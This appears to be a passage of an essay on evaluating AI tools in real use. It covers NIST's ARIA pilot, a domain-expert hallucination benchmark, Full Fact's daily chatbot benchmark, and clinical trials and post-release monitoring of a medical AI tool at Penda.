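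*Reality Check* (2025) recommends that field tests observe people over several sessions in partly controlled conditions, because people adapt to the technology. For example, someone who gets ten good recipes may stop checking the ingredients of the eleventh. NIST also expects field tests to show how often an application helps or harms people, and who is affected.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The three scenarios were TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. TV Spoilers shows why truth isn't enough, since an accurate account of how a series ends would be a failure. Annotators labelled the conversations, and the testers filled in questionnaires about their experience.

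NIST combined these data in measurement trees. The annotations and questionnaire answers are at the bottom, and each level above summarises the one below, for example by taking the mean or median. Readers can trace the figure at the top back to the annotations and check whether good results in model testing have offset bad results with ordinary users.

The published results don't show which application is best. *Branching Out* (2025) presents trees for three models, each on a different task, so that readers won't rank the models on pilot results that don't yet account for measurement uncertainty. NIST (2025) concludes that the three kinds of testing can produce useful indicators from both expert annotators and ordinary testers, which is a modest but reasonable result for a pilot. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that ARIA is not a certification scheme,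 and that later versions will let agencies and industries adjust the scores to the risks they are willing to accept.

### Bringing in experts from the start

Writing a benchmark for one field with people who work in it is cheaper than running a trial. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, argue that these experts have to be involved from the beginning, which they say they learned "the hard way".

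The researchers wrote 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnoses. A political consultant helped write the voting questions, such as whether people in Arizona need ID to vote, and answered them. The researchers wrote the medical questions themselves from public sources, and a physician who joined later answered them. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the same questions, and an automated system scored both sets of answers for signs of hallucination.

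On the medical questions, the physician got a much worse hallucination score than the model. The system counted about 15 factual claims in his answers and no references to evidence, compared with 5 claims and nearly 2 references in the model's answers. When the researchers asked what he would cite if he had to, he replied "med school". Doctors don't usually give patients references, so the test penalized him for following normal practice.

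Norman and colleagues attribute this to involving the physician too late. An expert who had helped design the test might well have warned them, but the scoring seems to be a bigger problem than the timing. For the voting questions, the total hallucination scores equal the number of claims minus the number of references, apart from rounding, so they don't depend on whether any claim is true. A doctor involved from the first day would still have scored badly, and a model could improve its score by adding irrelevant references.

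The case study also can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the field, because it had one expert in each field. The consultant may have scored better than the model because of joining early, or because people who explain election rules are used to citing the law.

Their broader argument is still convincing, because a specialist knows which mistakes matter and what a normal answer looks like. Experts can charge several hundred dollars an hour, but Norman and colleagues argue that this is tiny compared with the cost of training a model, and that any number of developers can share the benchmark. They also call expertise "evergreen" because it lasts until the science or law changes. Voting rules may change soon, so somebody also has to pay for updates.

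### Asking the same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has built a test around the questions its staff deal with. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. The chatbots repeated misinformation both before and after the charity published articles about the claims. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports dozens of major errors and describes the charity's plan for a public benchmark in which leading models answer the same questions every day.

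The benchmark has five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions. Full Fact published the first results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* in October 2026, after ten weeks of testing. Staff marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

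Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current. Several also gave a rule from one UK nation as if it applied in all four, which is the same mistake as giving someone the Medicaid limit for a different state. In a few cases, a model's answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

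Repeating the questions matters because most benchmarks record a single answer. A chatbot that is right six days out of seven has an 86 percent chance of passing a test on one random day, though it misleads everyone who asks on the seventh. Open Data Institute researchers found a similar problem when they tested 11 models on CitizenQuery-UK, a set of questions about government information. The models were competitive with one another, but their answers varied so much that they were hard to rely on.

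A daily test can't by itself show why an answer changed. The company may have updated its product, the chatbot may have found different web pages, or the answer may have varied by chance. Asking the same question several times in one day would help separate chance from the other causes.

Consistency can also conflict with timeliness. If a benefit rate changes on a Monday, a chatbot that still gives Sunday's answer is consistent but wrong. Graders therefore need to know when each fact changed to judge whether a different answer is an error.

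Twenty-two questions are too few to rank chatbots reliably, and most concern one country. But people who check such claims for a living review each answer carefully, and it's easy to see how an error would affect someone who relied on it.

### Slow trials and fast-changing models

A benchmark can produce a score on the day a company releases a model, but a trial takes much longer. The second Penda trial ended in July 2025, and the journal didn't accept the paper until June 2026. By then, GPT-4o was far behind the best models. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

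This doesn't make old trials useless, because a new model changes only some of the things they measure. People will probably still leave out symptoms, and busy clinicians will still dismiss alerts. Other results go out of date faster, such as how often the model's advice is unsafe. Anyone using an old trial has to judge which kind of result they are relying on.

The results may not carry over to other places either. Penda is a private urban network with electronic records and regular audits. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that its high standards left less room for improvement, so a clinic with weaker care might gain more. But a clinic with slow computers and nobody to coach its staff might gain less. The trials don't show which is more likely in a rural public clinic, and they provide even less evidence about a chatbot that answers patients' messages in Leeds.

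One response is to run small trials often. The clinic in Leeds could have some volunteers use its chatbot on written scenarios while others use a search engine, then repeat the trial when the vendor changes the model. With about 270 people in each group, the trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 44 to 56 percent in the share who choose the right action, which is the gap between the users and the models alone in the Oxford trial.

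Small trials are much less useful for rare outcomes. To have the same chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0 to 1.5 percent, about what Agweyu and colleagues estimated, a trial would need roughly 10,800 patients in each group. It would need even more if each clinician treated many of the patients. For events as rare as deaths and hospital admissions, Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need over 100,000 patients. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If the clinic tested ten updates that made no difference, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one appeared to have a statistically significant effect.

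The other response is to keep monitoring a model after release. Penda's managers could see the inputs and outputs of more than 8,000 model calls a day. They also ran the tool in a "shadow mode" for clinicians in the control group, which recorded alerts without displaying them. A clinic could use the same method to test a replacement model on real cases before anyone relied on it.

Shadow mode shows what a model would have advised, but not whether users would have acted on the advice. In the first month at Penda, clinicians who could see the red alerts left almost as many unresolved as clinicians who couldn't. Managers noticed because they were tracking this, which led to the coaching.

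Penda also reviewed reports of patient harm. In one case, an infant died after the tool recommended oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the tool's red alerts. They weren't reliably visible at that stage of the rollout, a fault that no test of the model's medical knowledge would have found.

Monitoring that relies on complaints will miss errors that patients don't notice. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9 percent of patients who had received inappropriate medication sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 percent of those who had received only appropriate medication. The patients given inappropriate medication may have been pleased to leave with the antibiotics they wanted. To catch mistakes like these, doctors would have to review a random sample of all cases.
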